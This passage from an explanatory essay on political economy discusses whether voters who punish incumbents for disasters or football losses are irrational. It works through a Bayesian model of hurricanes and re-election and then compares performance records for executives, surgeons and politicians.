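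Other researchers studied events unrelated to government. *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance* (Healy, Malhotra and Mo, 2010) reported that a win by the local college football team in the ten days before an election gave the party in office an extra 1.6 percentage points of the vote. Fowler and Montagnes (2015) replied in *College football, elections, and false-positive results in observational research* that this was probably a coincidence. They found that the effect was no stronger where in theory it should be, and they found no effect for professional football. If the effect is real, the voters' behaviour is hard to defend, because a football score is not evidence of a governor's performance.

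### Why a rational voter may respond to a disaster

In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, the political scientists Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg (2018) explain why hurricanes differ from oil prices. They accept that a rational voter doesn't blame a governor for a hurricane, but a hurricane tests things that an ordinary year does not, such as whether the governor maintained the flood defences and can organise an evacuation. It therefore changes how much voters learn about the governor, which can change how they vote.

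Suppose a governor has a 60 per cent chance of being competent and her challenger a 50 per cent chance. Voters see only whether the state had a good or bad year. As in Kartik and colleagues' model, each voter picks whoever seems likely to do better next, since a large electorate can't coordinate on a longer-term plan.

| | Ordinary year | Hurricane year |
|---|---|---|
| Able governor: year goes well | 95% | 70% |
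| Less able governor: year goes well | 93% | 30% |
| Governor's reputation if it goes well | 61% | 78% |
| Governor's reputation if it goes badly | 52% | 39% |
| Chance that it goes badly | 6% | 46% |
| **Chance of re-election** | **100%** | **54%** |

Voters learn so little from the result in an ordinary year that the governor stays ahead of her challenger whatever happens, but a bad result in a hurricane year puts her behind. A hurricane therefore lowers her chance of re-election from 100 to 54 per cent, even though every voter knows that she did not cause the storm and judges her by the standard of a hurricane year.

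The voters are not biased against her, since her average reputation after the hurricane is still 60 per cent. They also choose better in a hurricane year, because they keep her only if she does well. The chance that the winner is able is then 0.54 × 78 + 0.46 × 50, or 65 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in an ordinary year, when they keep her.

Now suppose the governor starts behind, with a 40 per cent chance of being able. In an ordinary year she always loses, because even a good result leaves her at about 40 per cent. In a hurricane year, a good result lifts her to 61 per cent and she wins, so her chance of re-election rises from zero to 46 per cent. More information hurts incumbents who are ahead and helps those who are behind. Most incumbents have already won at least one election, so they probably start ahead. Disasters could therefore hurt incumbents on average even if no voter made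 a mistake.

This makes studies such as Wolfers's much harder to interpret. A researcher can show that an event outside the governor's control changed votes without showing that voters were irrational. The same applies to the chief executives who lost their jobs in bad years. Schäfer explains those dismissals with essentially the same argument, applied to boards instead of voters.

However, the argument shows only that a response can be rational. Whether it is depends on how much the event reveals. It is easy to believe that a hurricane reveals more than an ordinary year. But voters reward governors for high oil prices as well as punishing them for low ones, so applying the argument to oil requires assuming that a governor's results become less informative as the price rises. That is possible if any governor can look competent when oil money is pouring in, but it would need evidence.

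The example also suggests a way to test whether voters are learning from a disaster or simply blaming whoever is in office. If they are learning, the disaster should help incumbents who were behind beforehand, and incumbents who handle it well should gain. If they are simply blaming, it should hurt incumbents whether they were ahead or behind. The average effect across all incumbents can't distinguish the two.

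### What each record allows

Surgery is the only one of the three settings in which the usual record is really binary:

| | Record | What else the observer sees | What the main studies can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executives** | Graded, though boards seem to use zero and the market index as pass marks | Accounts, plans and rivals' results | Boards react to the sign of a tiny return. The reason for more dismissals in downturns remains disputed |
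| **Surgeons** | A death or a survival for each patient | The patient's condition, and for a referring doctor, past cases | Doctors react differently to the same result from men and women. Publishing death rates changes who gets an operation |
| **Politicians** | Graded, such as income and jobs, with a yes-or-no vote at the end | News, party and the state of the country | Votes respond to events that no governor caused. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the events reveal |

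A surgeon who loses one doctor's referrals still operates on other doctors' patients, so Sarsons could check whether a death predicted more deaths. Researchers can't make the same check when a board dismisses an executive or voters remove a governor, because they can't observe how the next few years in that job would have gone.
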